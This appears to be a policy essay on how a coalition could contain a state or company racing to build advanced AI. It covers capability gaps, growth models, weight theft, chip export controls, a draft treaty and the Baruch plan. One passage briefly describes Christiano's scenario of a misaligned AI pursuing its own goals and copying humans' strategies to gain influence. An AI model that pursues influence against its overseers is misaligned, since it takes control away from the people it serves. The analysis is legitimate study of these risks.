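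A small state has almost no compute, but it can download a good model. Since January 2026, the best models with freely available weights have been four months behind the best closed ones on average, according to Epoch AI. Such a state could not run enough copies to compete in research, but it could still carry out attacks that need only a few hundred agents, like the print-server campaign.

None of these shares is secure, because the stock of chips grows quickly. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, 60% of the world's compute is less than a year old. If the United States stopped adding chips while the world total kept growing at that pace, its share would fall from 72% to 29% in a year.

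### How far behind the followers are

Since 2023, every model at the frontier has come from the United States. On Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) found a gap of about eight months when it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the strongest Chinese model it had evaluated.

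CAISI estimated each model's ability and each question's difficulty together. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800. Every additional 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a given task, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 12 times as high as DeepSeek V4's. On the tests DeepSeek chose for its own report, DeepSeek V4 looked only about two months behind.

Other sources report almost no gap between the top American and Chinese models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) says it has nearly closed, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts it at around 3 percent. Scores can be close even when models are many months apart, because good models all do well on easy tests. In CAISI's results, DeepSeek V4 got 90% on a set of graduate-level science questions and GPT-5.5 got 96%, but on an unpublished test of rewriting programs in another language, they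 got 44% and 78%.

*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) measures the lag in two ways. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, roughly matched the American frontier of four to five months earlier. The forward-looking gap is longer, at nearly nine months, because the leading Chinese developers would need until late December to match Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic launched in April. This second gap is more relevant to containment because it measures how long the coalition has before the holdout can do what the coalition can do now, but it is less certain because it depends on a forecast.

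British and American government testers also found Kimi K3 significantly weaker at hacking than the newest frontier models (UK AISI and CAISI, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). By November, Ahmed was reporting in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* (2026) that Chinese models might fall as much as nine months behind.

All these comparisons use models that developers have shown to outsiders. Anthropic's staff had a version of Mythos Preview six weeks before its launch, so the real American lead is probably longer than the measured one, unless Chinese developers hold their models back for just as long.

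The lead is still surprisingly short given the difference in compute. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Followers can learn from the leader's published work, and they know which approaches succeed. A coalition with nine tenths of the world's compute should therefore not expect to be many years ahead of a racer with the remaining tenth.

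### What a lead is worth

Whether a lead grows depends on how capability feeds back into further progress. A simple model says that capability x grows at the rate

dx/dt = k · x^(1+φ)

where k is a constant and φ measures the feedback. If φ is zero, growth is exponential and two actors keep the same ratio. If φ is positive, the more capable actor also has the higher percentage growth rate, so the ratio widens. If φ is negative, the ratio narrows. The table starts with a leader four times as capable as its follower and assumes that neither learns from the other.

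| φ | Ratio at the start | After the leader grows tenfold | After it grows a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 4 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.2 | 4 | 7.8 | 19 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 17 | 121 |

Research on intelligence explosions gives some idea of φ. An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems improve AI, and the improved systems then do so faster. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, ask how many times the efficiency of AI software doubles when the total research effort doubles. Call this number r. If AI does all the research and compute stays fixed, better software means proportionally more research labor, and φ in the model above becomes

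φ = β(r − 1)

where β measures how quickly new improvements get harder to find. Progress accelerates if r is above 1.

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Tom Houlden used a range for r of 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2. If β is 0.5, a value chosen only for illustration, φ ranges from −0.3 to 1.3, with a median of 0.1. These estimates slightly favor a widening lead but are consistent with a shrinking one. Experiments also need compute, which researchers cannot multiply by writing better software, and r should fall as software approaches its limits, so a lead might widen for some time and then narrow.

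A steady lag between leader and follower is consistent with any value of φ, so it can't be used to estimate φ. In this model, the follower always reaches each capability level a fixed number of months after the leader, but φ affects how large a capability gap those months represent. A seven-month lead is a factor of 2 if capability doubles every seven months, and a factor of 128 if it doubles every month. With a steady seven-month lag, the coalition could therefore be pulling far ahead of the holdout in capability, or falling hopelessly behind if the holdout is the leader.

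The best-known measure of current speed is the length of task that AI can complete, in terms of how long the task would take a skilled person. METR (November 2026), a research group that evaluates AI, found in "AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure" that the length models manage half the time is doubling about every 3.6 months. A six-month lead is then worth a factor of

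2^(6/3.6) ≈ 3.2

and a six-week delay costs a factor of about 1.3. An eight-month lead, like the one CAISI measured, is worth about 4.7.

Task length does not measure power, however. An AI that can do a three-week programming job is not three times as likely to win a war as one that can do a one-week job. The choice of scale even affects whether φ appears to be positive or negative. On Epoch AI's index, the frontier has risen by a steady 14 points a year since September 2024, although the index covers much the same AIs as the task-length trend. This is linear growth, or φ = −1, so a six-month lead is always 7 points. The growth model is informative only if x measures something that contributes to both research and power, such as the amount of useful work an actor's AIs can do, and nobody has a good measure of that.

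### Copying the racer's strategy

A majority might be able to keep its share of influence even if its lead doesn't widen. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued for this in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). Suppose an AI with goals of its own controls 1% of the world's resources and humans control the other 99%. The humans could divide into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI. If every group can copy the AI's plan and pursue influence as effectively as it does, then by symmetry each should expect to end up with as much influence as the AI, so the AI can expect only 1% of future influence.

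The assumption is that a group of humans can always find a plan about as good as that of an AI with similar resources. The same reasoning applies to a human holdout. If a coalition has 90% of resources and the holdout has 10%, the coalition can run nine copies of the holdout's plan, which limits the holdout to an expected share of one tenth. If the split is 60% to 40%, the coalition can run only one full copy, so symmetry alone guarantees it no more than half. If the holdout is American and has 72%, the coalition's 28% is not enough to run even one full copy.

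These limits apply only to the holdout's average share, which is a serious weakness for a risk-averse coalition. If the winner takes everything, a holdout with an expected share of one tenth has a 10% chance of ruling the world, and the members joined the settlement to avoid that kind of gamble. Strategy stealing can keep the holdout from gaining on average, but to be safe the coalition also has to prevent a contest that one side can win outright.

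Copying can also fail. Christiano mainly worries that humans may not be able to make AI serve their goals as well as a misaligned AI serves its own. In that case the 99 groups would have the same resources as the AI but get less from them. People are also easier to kill and manipulate than software.

A human holdout lacks some of these advantages but has others. It can keep its plan secret until it acts, and a plan that succeeds in a day leaves the coalition no time to copy it. The coalition's AI could perhaps think of the same plan in advance, but a majority might refuse to use it if, for example, it involved threatening to kill millions of people. The coalition would then need a defense other than copying the plan. The symmetry argument also assumes that the resources every plan uses are proportional to the size of the group carrying it out, but an engineered virus might need only a tiny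 fraction of what even a small holdout has.

### Spending the lead on safety

The coalition wants to make its AI safe, which takes time and compute. *Racing to the precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models a race in which safety slows teams down. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is also the probability that its AI will not cause a disaster. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. A team values winning safely at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams.

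Suppose there are two teams that know each other's capability, and Δ is the gap between them. The most safety the leader can afford is

s = Δ/e

or 1 if that is smaller. If the leader were any more careful, the other team would do better by cutting its own safety and overtaking.

With a gap of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader can maintain a safety level of 0.6. Against a team that considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster, such as an expansionist holdout, enmity is 1 and the leader can maintain only 0.3, which leaves a 70% chance of catastrophe. A larger lead therefore lets the coalition develop AI more safely, but the same lead allows less safety against a more hostile holdout. Armstrong and his co-authors also found that adding teams can raise the danger, which is one reason for the coalition's members to develop AI together. Danger can also rise when teams know more about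 each other's progress, because a leader that sees a rival close behind has a reason to take more risks.

Anthropic used part of its lead this way in late 2026. On November 30, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2" that the company had delayed its next model's pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Smaller experiments would continue, and Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable.

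The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in "Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'" (December 2026) that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days. A figure so far below six weeks is plausible if other companies keep going and Anthropic continues its own research in the meantime. METR's trend rises by less than 2% in two or three days.

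The estimate measures how much time the world gains and leaves out how much of its lead Anthropic loses. The company could fall up to six weeks behind American rivals that did not pause. Chinese developers are four to eight months behind, so a six-week delay would use up between a sixth and a third of the lead over them. Anthropic would still be ahead of them after one such delay but might not be after several in a row.

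A pause by the whole coalition would gain much more time than a pause by one member. *America First*, by mtslive, raises the possibility that the United States could slow down without waiting for China, although the usual case for a global agreement assumes that China would then overtake. The forward gap is almost nine months, so American developers could stand still for about that long before Chinese models matched theirs. The pause might last a little longer, because the followers would have no new American models to learn from. But it would use up the entire safety budget at once and leave the coalition with no lead when it resumed.

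### Theft and imitation

A holdout can also close the gap by stealing model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Whoever copies the weights has the model. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that no developer can get far enough ahead to dominate the world if rivals can keep taking its weights. They cite a scale of five security levels, the highest of which would withstand a top-priority operation by one of the most capable states. AI companies were then at about level two or three, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum thought reaching levels four and five would take much longer than a few months.

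A slight lead is probably not enough to dominate anyone. If AI advances through a series of capability levels, a state at level 30 might overpower one at level 15 but not one at level 29. This makes theft a very effective way to offset a rival's lead, since the thief only has to stay close. Theft also limits what a lone racer can gain, because the coalition can use its members' many intelligence services to steal from it.

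A country that steals model weights still needs chips to run them. Delaney notes in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that China might count on catching up quickly with stolen models, but that its shortage of compute could keep it from competing even with the same models. If a holdout with a tenth of the world's compute stole the coalition's best model, its AI would be equally clever, but it could run only about one copy for every nine the coalition ran. That would be a severe handicap in research or in a war fought by large numbers of machines, but it would matter much less if the holdout needed only one good idea or one successful attack.

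Distillation, which means training a model on a better model's answers, can give a follower part of the same benefit without a break-in. Anthropic has repeatedly traced such attempts to Chinese developers. scaling01 found that Chinese models had been improving faster than American ones on one popular index since sometime between August and October 2025, and suggested distillation as one cause. Other explanations are that catching up is easier than leading and that developers train for well-known tests. Distillation copies what a model can already do, so a holdout that relied on it would struggle to take the lead.

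φ alone may not decide who wins, because the growth model assumes that each actor improves independently, while real followers draw on the leader's work. Imitation therefore steadily erodes the coalition's advantage while it leads. If the holdout takes the lead, imitation is the coalition's best hope of catching up, and the holdout's obvious response is to stop publishing, stop selling access and guard its weights.

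### How much a majority loses by being a coalition

A single actor can put everything into racing, while a coalition has to persuade its members to contribute. Take a coalition with 90% of the world's compute facing a holdout with 10%, and suppose that the coalition

- gives only a third of its compute to developing frontier AI, because its members have customers to serve;
- loses a third of that to duplicated work and incompatible systems;
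- spends 30% of what remains on safety.

The coalition's advantage falls from 9:1 to 3:1, then to 2:1, and finally to 1.4:1. The fractions are invented, but the first is plausible, since even the five best-equipped developers were using less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

If the members don't pool their work at all, only the coalition's largest single project competes with the holdout to build the next model. But pooling makes theft more likely, because each member with access to the best model is another place to steal it from. If ten members each have an independent 5% chance of a serious leak in a given year, the chance of at least one leak is about 40%. Members may also hold back their best ideas for fear that a partner will use them to become the next holdout. How much the coalition loses to leaks and withheld ideas depends on how a joint project divides control,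 but some loss seems unavoidable.

Some duplication is useful because separate projects may try different methods, and if one project's AI turns out to be misaligned, the others can help detect it. If the coalition relied on a single model, one mistake could ruin the whole effort. Splitting the work slows total growth only a little when φ is zero or negative, so the coalition could then run several projects, but when φ is well above zero, splitting the work can lose the coalition its lead.

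### Whether one leader could outgrow everyone

The holdout might overtake the coalition without attacking anybody. In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Davidson argued that a country with a lead in AI could come to produce the great majority of the world's output by growing faster, because accelerating growth magnifies an early advantage. If so, starting with a majority would not protect the coalition.

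The growth model shows when this could happen. Suppose the holdout has 40% of the world's capability and six coalition members have 10% each. If φ is 0.5 and the members work separately, each grows only 2.3-fold while the holdout grows tenfold, and the holdout's share rises from 40% to 74%. If the six had pooled their capability at the start, they would have been the larger actor, and the holdout's share would have fallen to about 25% by the time their pooled capability had grown tenfold.

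The danger is smaller if φ is closer to 0.1. If the members still worked separately, the holdout would have a 48% share after growing tenfold and 58% after growing a hundredfold. That rise is worrying but slow enough for the members to notice and combine. A lot therefore depends on r, estimates of which range from well below 1 to well above it.

Accelerating growth would leave a holdout with 10% of the world's compute further and further behind a pooled majority. The holdout could win only by finding a better method, stealing one, or starting an intelligence explosion while the coalition held back. Delaney argues that a small initial lead could expand quickly once one side has automated AI research. If the holdout were the United States, or a company with most of the country's compute, it would already be the larger actor and wouldn't need any of these routes to win.

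Outgrowing the world also takes more than software. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite work by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who think a country is unlikely to quickly turn AI advances into military dominance, partly because strength in war depends on having large numbers of weapons. The holdout would also need land, metals and energy for its robots and factories, and would have to buy some of them from the coalition. The coalition could slow the holdout by refusing to trade, though this would also reduce its own growth somewhat.

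Growth must eventually slow as resources run out, and then the followers begin to catch up. In the model, they reach each level the same number of months after the leader, so a holdout that was eight months ahead at the start would be overwhelmingly superior for a matter of months. It would have to make its advantage permanent in that time, perhaps by disarming the others or by claiming resources, such as those in space, before anyone else could reach them.

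## Cutting the holdout off from chips, model weights and expertise

The coalition can also protect its lead by slowing the holdout down. To get advanced AI, the holdout needs either chips and people who know how to use them, or a model that someone else has trained. Chips are the easiest of these to withhold, because few companies can make them and they can't be copied like a file.

### Who controls the chip supply chain

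Chipmaking depends on lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns onto silicon. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced kind, which uses extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. The American company Nvidia designs most AI chips, but TSMC in Taiwan fabricates them. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, and they think only two or three plants can run the process used to make most AI chips.

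Two or three companies dominate high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that feeds data to the processor. Packaging joins the processor and memory into one unit. A customer who cannot buy the finished chips may still be able to rent them through the cloud.

| Link | Main suppliers | Rough time to replace them | Member the coalition most needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | ASML | A decade or more | Netherlands |
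| Advanced fabrication | TSMC | Five years or more | Taiwan |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Two years or more | South Korea |
| Packaging | TSMC and specialist firms | A few years | Taiwan |
| Cloud access | Mostly American companies | Months, if others have chips to rent | United States |

The times are guesses for a state that starts with little of its own. ASML took about two decades to get from early EUV research to machines fit for mass production, though a follower would know that the method works. China already makes AI chips without EUV by printing in several passes with older machines, which is slower and wastes more chips. The United States restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to China in December 2024, and almost two years later no Chinese maker was producing it in volume, according to Downing (2026), in *China's memory giants have a record year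 as Huawei ships HBM*.

Making an AI chip requires every step in the supply chain, so the coalition can stop production by blocking any one of them. To block a step, though, it needs nearly all of that step's suppliers. If South Korea stayed out, the holdout could buy Korean memory but would still lack processors. If Taiwan stayed out, the coalition could withhold memory from the holdout and deny TSMC new lithography machines and spare parts, though the machines TSMC already owns would keep working for some time. Even without the Netherlands, the coalition could stop ASML from building new machines, because American and German firms make essential parts for them.

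A coalition without the United States could cut off most of the new chips going to an American holdout, whose large share of the world's compute would then shrink quickly.

### Export controls and the H200

The United States runs the most important controls on these supplies. Since October 2022, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has required licenses to export advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. American rules also cover many chips that foreign companies make with American technology, so they can stop TSMC from selling to a Chinese customer. If a chip designer lacks approval, BIS presumes that its advanced processors will go into data centers, and the manufacturer has to show otherwise or get a license.

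A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 extends the controls to rented computing. BIS (2026) said the aim was to stop customers from using data centers in third countries to get around the restrictions. An exporter now needs a license if it knows that its chips will go to a data center, anywhere in the world, that provides "significant" computing to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, gives the threshold for "significant" as 12 million units of processing performance. That is about 760 H100s.

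The limit applies to a single data center or several linked ones. A Chinese developer might still rent chips at many unlinked sites, each just below the limit. Those chips would be enough to run a great many agents but awkward for training one large model. The rule also requires licenses for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where BIS saw a risk that buyers would pass chips on. American-owned companies in those countries are exempt if the exporter reports the sale.

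US policy on selling Nvidia's H200, a powerful chip for training and running AI, to China has changed several times. The Express Tribune's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that President Trump, after a summit with Xi Jinping in 2025, said he would let approved Chinese customers buy the chip. In January 2026 the US government began reviewing applications one by one, and it approved sales to ten companies, including Alibaba and Tencent. The head of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) pressed staff to speed up the approvals, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

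Beijing then held the chips back. *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reported in July that deliveries were still negligible. The first ones arrived in August under Chinese import licenses. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) explained that the US allowed each company up to about 100,000 chips, but the company had to keep most of them outside the mainland. By November, several large internet companies had about 10,000 each, while around 600,000 chips were in Hong Kong awaiting permission. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter ending October 25. In November it announced, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping them.

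Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. Scher and colleagues think smugglers had probably taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China by late 2025, a range that includes Epoch AI's estimate of 660,000. An H200 has about the same processing power as an H100, so the H200s waiting in Hong Kong would add nearly as much compute as all the smuggled chips. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that members of Congress are also examining whether American officials mishandled an investigation into suspected chip diversion.

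### China's own chips

Chinese chips are taking over the home market. *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) reported in June that the two companies were set to dominate sales of chips for AI servers. Huawei expects to have one version of its next processor, the Ascend 960, ready in the first quarter of 2027, nine months ahead of schedule. It plans a new chip every year through 2029, according to *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* (Ma, 2026) in the state-run Global Times. Huawei's chips still trail Nvidia's best, and the company is trying to narrow the gap with large clusters and its own memory, according to *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (The Straits Times, 2026).

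Memory may be the tightest remaining chokepoint. The Chinese company CXMT has begun mass production of a new generation of ordinary memory, but AI processors need high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Huawei is shipping its own brand of HBM without saying who makes it. The supply will run out if it comes from a stockpile of foreign-made memory, but if it comes from a new Chinese production line, the chokepoint is already weakening.

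### How a chokepoint wears out

Developers keep finding ways to get the same results with less compute, so a fixed limit on chips protects the coalition less each year. Suppose a dangerous system needs K times as much compute as the holdout can hide, and the requirement falls by a factor of g each year. The barrier lasts

ln K / ln g

years. If K is 1,000, that is about 6.3 years when the requirement falls threefold a year, and 3 years when it falls tenfold.

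*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives the newest estimate of g, pooling four measurements into a central rate of about 2.5-fold a year. The main measurement tracks how quickly the compute needed to run a model at a fixed score on graduate-level science questions has fallen, excluding improvements in hardware. The other three concern training, which is the relevant measure for a holdout that has to build its own model. The main one is more relevant if the holdout has stolen a model.

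Other estimates vary widely. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites a rate of about sixfold for modern models but uses threefold in its own conservative calculation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looked for individual models that matched earlier ones with less compute. The yearly reductions in compute ranged from twofold to 400-fold, with a median of about tenfold, but the data were sparse and the paper calls the method quite unreliable.

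| Source | Yearly fall in compute needed | How long a 1,000-fold barrier lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli, central estimate | 2.5-fold | 7.5 years |
| Tadepalli, range | 1.52- to 7.5-fold | 16.5 to 3.4 years |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 2- to 6-fold | 10 to 3.9 years |
| *From AGI to ASI*, higher estimate | 6-fold | 3.9 years |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, median | 10-fold | 3 years |

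The best current guess seems to be a rate of 2.5- to 3-fold a year, which gives the coalition six or seven years. It could have less time if the holdout's hidden compute also grows. Hardware performance per dollar has long improved about 1.5-fold a year. If the holdout could keep buying or making better chips on a fixed budget, a central estimate of 7.5 years would fall to 5.2.

Progress also comes in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. Another jump of that size would equal 1.8 years of progress at threefold a year, so the barrier would fail that much sooner, perhaps with little warning.

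A small project might benefit less from new methods, but any serious hidden project would be too large for this to help the coalition much. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that many gains depend on scale. One estimate puts the past decade's total gain at 22,000-fold, but it could be only about twentyfold for training runs of 10^16 arithmetic operations. At that pace, a thousandfold barrier would last 23 years. However, runs of that size are very small, since 16 H100s can do 10^16 operations in less than a second.

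All these rates come from a period when people did most of the research. In Tadepalli's model, AI progress becomes self-accelerating in 49% of simulations. That figure reflects the spread of published data and is not a forecast. If the coalition's own AI speeds up research and the results leak, the coalition will gradually weaken its own restrictions on the holdout.

### Stolen, published and copied models

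The barrier depends on the holdout having to train a dangerous system itself. If the holdout steals one, it needs only enough compute to run it, so a theft can suddenly remove years of protection.

One way to protect model weights from theft is to limit how fast data can leave the data center. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. A thief could copy it in about five minutes over a connection of 25 gigabits a second. If the data center capped outgoing data at one megabyte a second, the theft would take more than 11 days, which would give security staff a chance to notice. Customers would still get their answers, since text takes up very little space. The limit wouldn't stop an employee from carrying the weights out on a drive, so the developer also has to restrict who can reach them.

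American export law gives little help here. In January 2025 the government created export controls on some model weights as part of the broader AI Diffusion Rule. It said that May that it would not enforce the rule, and the November 2026 rule formally removed the category for model weights.

Security can't keep model weights from a holdout once a developer publishes them. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10^24 operations by mid-2025, many of them with public weights. Nobody can recall published weights, and as long as developers keep publishing, even a small holdout can stay within months of the frontier. Even if the coalition agreed to stop publishing, one capable developer outside it could supply everyone else.

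A holdout can also gain capability, though more slowly, by training on a rival's outputs. If this cut the compute it needed by a factor of ten, the danger would arrive 2.1 years sooner, assuming a threefold gain each year. Developers can watch for customers who collect answers in bulk, although a determined copier can spread its requests over many accounts. The surest defense is to stop selling access to the best models, but the coalition would then lose income that pays for its research.

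### A draft treaty to halt superintelligence

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a draft treaty that combines most of these controls. The United States and China would lead a coalition that stops everyone, including its own members, from building superintelligence until it is safe. Scher and colleagues think this could take decades.

The treaty would ban any training run of more than 10^24 operations. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times that many. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors and could use only approved methods. The limit for further training of existing models would be 10^23, because developers have already published so many. Scher and colleagues admit that nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous, so they chose low limits.

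Within 120 days, each member would have to move every cluster of more than 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) into a declared facility. The owners could keep their chips and keep running existing models. Inspectors would use cameras and power measurements to check for secret training. They could also require slow connections between chips, which allow a model to run but make it very hard to train one.

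To keep the barrier effective, the treaty would restrict research on more efficient training, better AI chips and ways of spreading training over many small sites. Each country would track its experts, and American and Chinese officials would interview some of them. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. They point to a center founded in 1994 that gave former Soviet nuclear scientists peaceful work to keep them from selling their skills.

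Such measures could deprive a small state or a company of expertise, but they could hardly do the same to a large country. Three leading Chinese models from 2024 and 2025 each had between 168 and 199 credited contributors. These people already know how to build frontier AI, and a holdout could forbid them to leave.

States outside the treaty could not normally buy AI chips or the machines to make them, which would give them a reason to join. They could rent monitored chips at first, but members might later end that too. Even members would need American and Chinese consent to buy chipmaking machines, because a country could build factories, withdraw from the treaty and keep making chips for years. A suspected violator would have five days to explain itself. Members could then demand more monitoring, confiscate hardware, impose sanctions or visa bans and, as a last resort, use sabotage or force.

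This arrangement works much better against a small holdout than a large one. Every member of the treaty's executive council must consent to an inspection of a suspected site. The council's first members would be the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of itself, and each would have to rely on its own intelligence agencies to catch the other breaking the treaty. Scher and colleagues accept that no agreement works without both countries.

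The treaty would also take away the coalition's main advantage, its lead in AI. If members stop improving their AI and a hidden project succeeds, they will have no better system to counter it with.

### Finding a hidden project

Large data centers are hard to hide. An H100 uses about as much electricity as an average American home, so 100,000 of them need the power supply of a small city. Satellites can see the transmission lines and waste heat. Investigators can also follow sales records, question the technicians who build data centers, and inspect other heavy users of electricity, such as aluminum smelters, for hidden chips.

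The next table combines Scher and colleagues' judgments about detection with the time each cluster would need to reach the treaty's limit. The last column shows how long the same result would take after four years if efficiency improved threefold a year.

| H100s in the cluster | Can the coalition find it? | Time to reach 10^24 operations | Time for the same result four years later |
|---|---|---|---|
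| 100,000 | Easily | 3 hours | 2 minutes |
| 10,000 | Probably | 1.2 days | 21 minutes |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 12 days | 3.5 hours |
| 100 | With difficulty | 4 months | 1.4 days |
| 16 | With great difficulty | 2 years | 9 days |

A cluster that the coalition might never find could therefore break the limit within two weeks. The limit is deliberately low, so this would not be an immediate disaster. A thousand H100s running for a year could do about 3 × 10^25 operations. If a dangerous system needed a thousand times that, the holdout would still be years away, but the coalition would have to keep lowering its limits and so search for smaller and smaller clusters.

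People may report a project whose hardware goes undetected. The treaty would protect whistleblowers and offer them asylum. If each member of a project had an independent 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, a project of 200 people would have an 87% chance of exposure that year, and a team of ten would have a 10% chance. A government could reduce the risk by choosing loyal staff and telling most of them very little.

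Scher and colleagues concede that a few researchers with ordinary computers might develop a different kind of AI undetected. They also cannot rule out secret work inside military facilities, or a state that sabotages the search for chips on its own territory. Detection also does not stop open defiance. A state that never joined the agreement breaks no promise by building large data centers, and may not try to hide them.

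Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that perfect verification is impossible and that the aim should be to make cheating detectable and the consequences severe enough to deter it. If discovery meant certain defeat, the risk of discovery would deter a risk-neutral holdout in the same way as the risk of retaliation, and a more generous offer from the coalition would again lower the chance of discovery needed to deter it. An expansionist holdout would try to cheat anyway, so every cluster the coalition failed to detect would matter.

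### Whether denial backfires

Critics object that cutting a rival off makes it more hostile and pushes it to become self-sufficient. Huawei's growing sales fit this view, and so does Beijing's decision to reduce its dependence on American technology by limiting H200 imports. A government undecided about racing may also see an embargo as proof that the coalition wants to keep it weak, and race out of fear.

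The H200 episode can also be used to defend export controls. Washington offered the chips and Chinese companies wanted them, but Beijing still held most of them back. By 2026 China was evidently pursuing self-sufficiency whether or not the United States was willing to sell. Earlier controls may well have started that effort, but lifting them did not end it. Chinese chips still trail Nvidia's best, and each year of delay gives the coalition more time to strengthen its defenses.

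Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how long the coalition needs it. Suppose an embargo cuts the holdout's compute to a quarter of what it would have been, but raises the yearly growth of its supply from 2.5-fold to threefold. The embargo leaves the holdout weaker for about 7.6 years and stronger after that. If growth rises to fourfold instead, the benefit lasts only about three years. These numbers are invented, but they suggest that denial works better for getting through a short dangerous period than as a permanent policy.

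The coalition can reduce the resentment by letting a state get chips if it joins and accepts inspections, as the draft treaty does. A frightened state might take that offer if it trusted the coalition to keep its word. An expansionist state would refuse, but it would have raced anyway, so the coalition loses little goodwill by denying it chips.

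## Joint international development and how it treats those who stay out

The coalition could also build the most advanced AI together and share the gains with anyone who agrees not to compete. Governments discussed a similar arrangement for atomic energy in 1946. In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) study that period for lessons on how to prevent an arms race while sharing a technology's benefits widely.

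### The plans of 1946

The Acheson-Lilienthal report, which the American government published in March 1946, proposed that an international authority control the world's uranium and run every plant that could make material for bombs. Countries would keep the safer work, such as most research. According to the IAEA Bulletin (1986), the ideas came largely from Robert Oppenheimer, wartime director of the Los Alamos laboratory. The authority would spread its plants over several countries, so that if one country seized the plants on its soil, the others would know at once and would still have the plants on theirs.

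The report deliberately avoided the subjects of punishment and the veto, as Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* explains. It relied on openness instead, so the plan depended entirely on American and Soviet cooperation, according to a Los Alamos National Laboratory history.

Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the American plan to the United Nations on June 14, addressed both subjects. His speech, reprinted in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan*, called for "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" of violators, and he wanted to prevent any country from vetoing its own penalty. The United States would give up its bombs only after the control system was working.

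The Soviet Union wanted a ban on atomic weapons first. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on documents from Stalin's archive, reports that foreign minister Vyacheslav Molotov condemned the plan as a way to preserve the American monopoly. That autumn he and Stalin accepted permanent international inspection, but only within the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto. On December 31 the UN's atomic energy commission endorsed Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none. The Department of Energy's *International Control* reports that the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, saying that the plan did not prohibit the bomb. The Soviet veto in the Security Council then kept the plan from going further.

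The vote helps explain why Soviet leaders would not give up the veto. They could count on only one other country in a body of twelve, so without a veto the majority could have found them guilty of a violation whenever it liked.

Better terms might not have changed Stalin's mind, though. In August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke, he had started a crash program to build a bomb. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet negotiator, concluded forty years later that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb and that Stalin understood President Truman would not give up America's. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949. The offer would have kept it behind when it had a good chance of catching up, so even a cautious government might have refused. The record fits both fear and ambition, and a coalition whose offer was refused today would find it just as hard to tell which was the cause.

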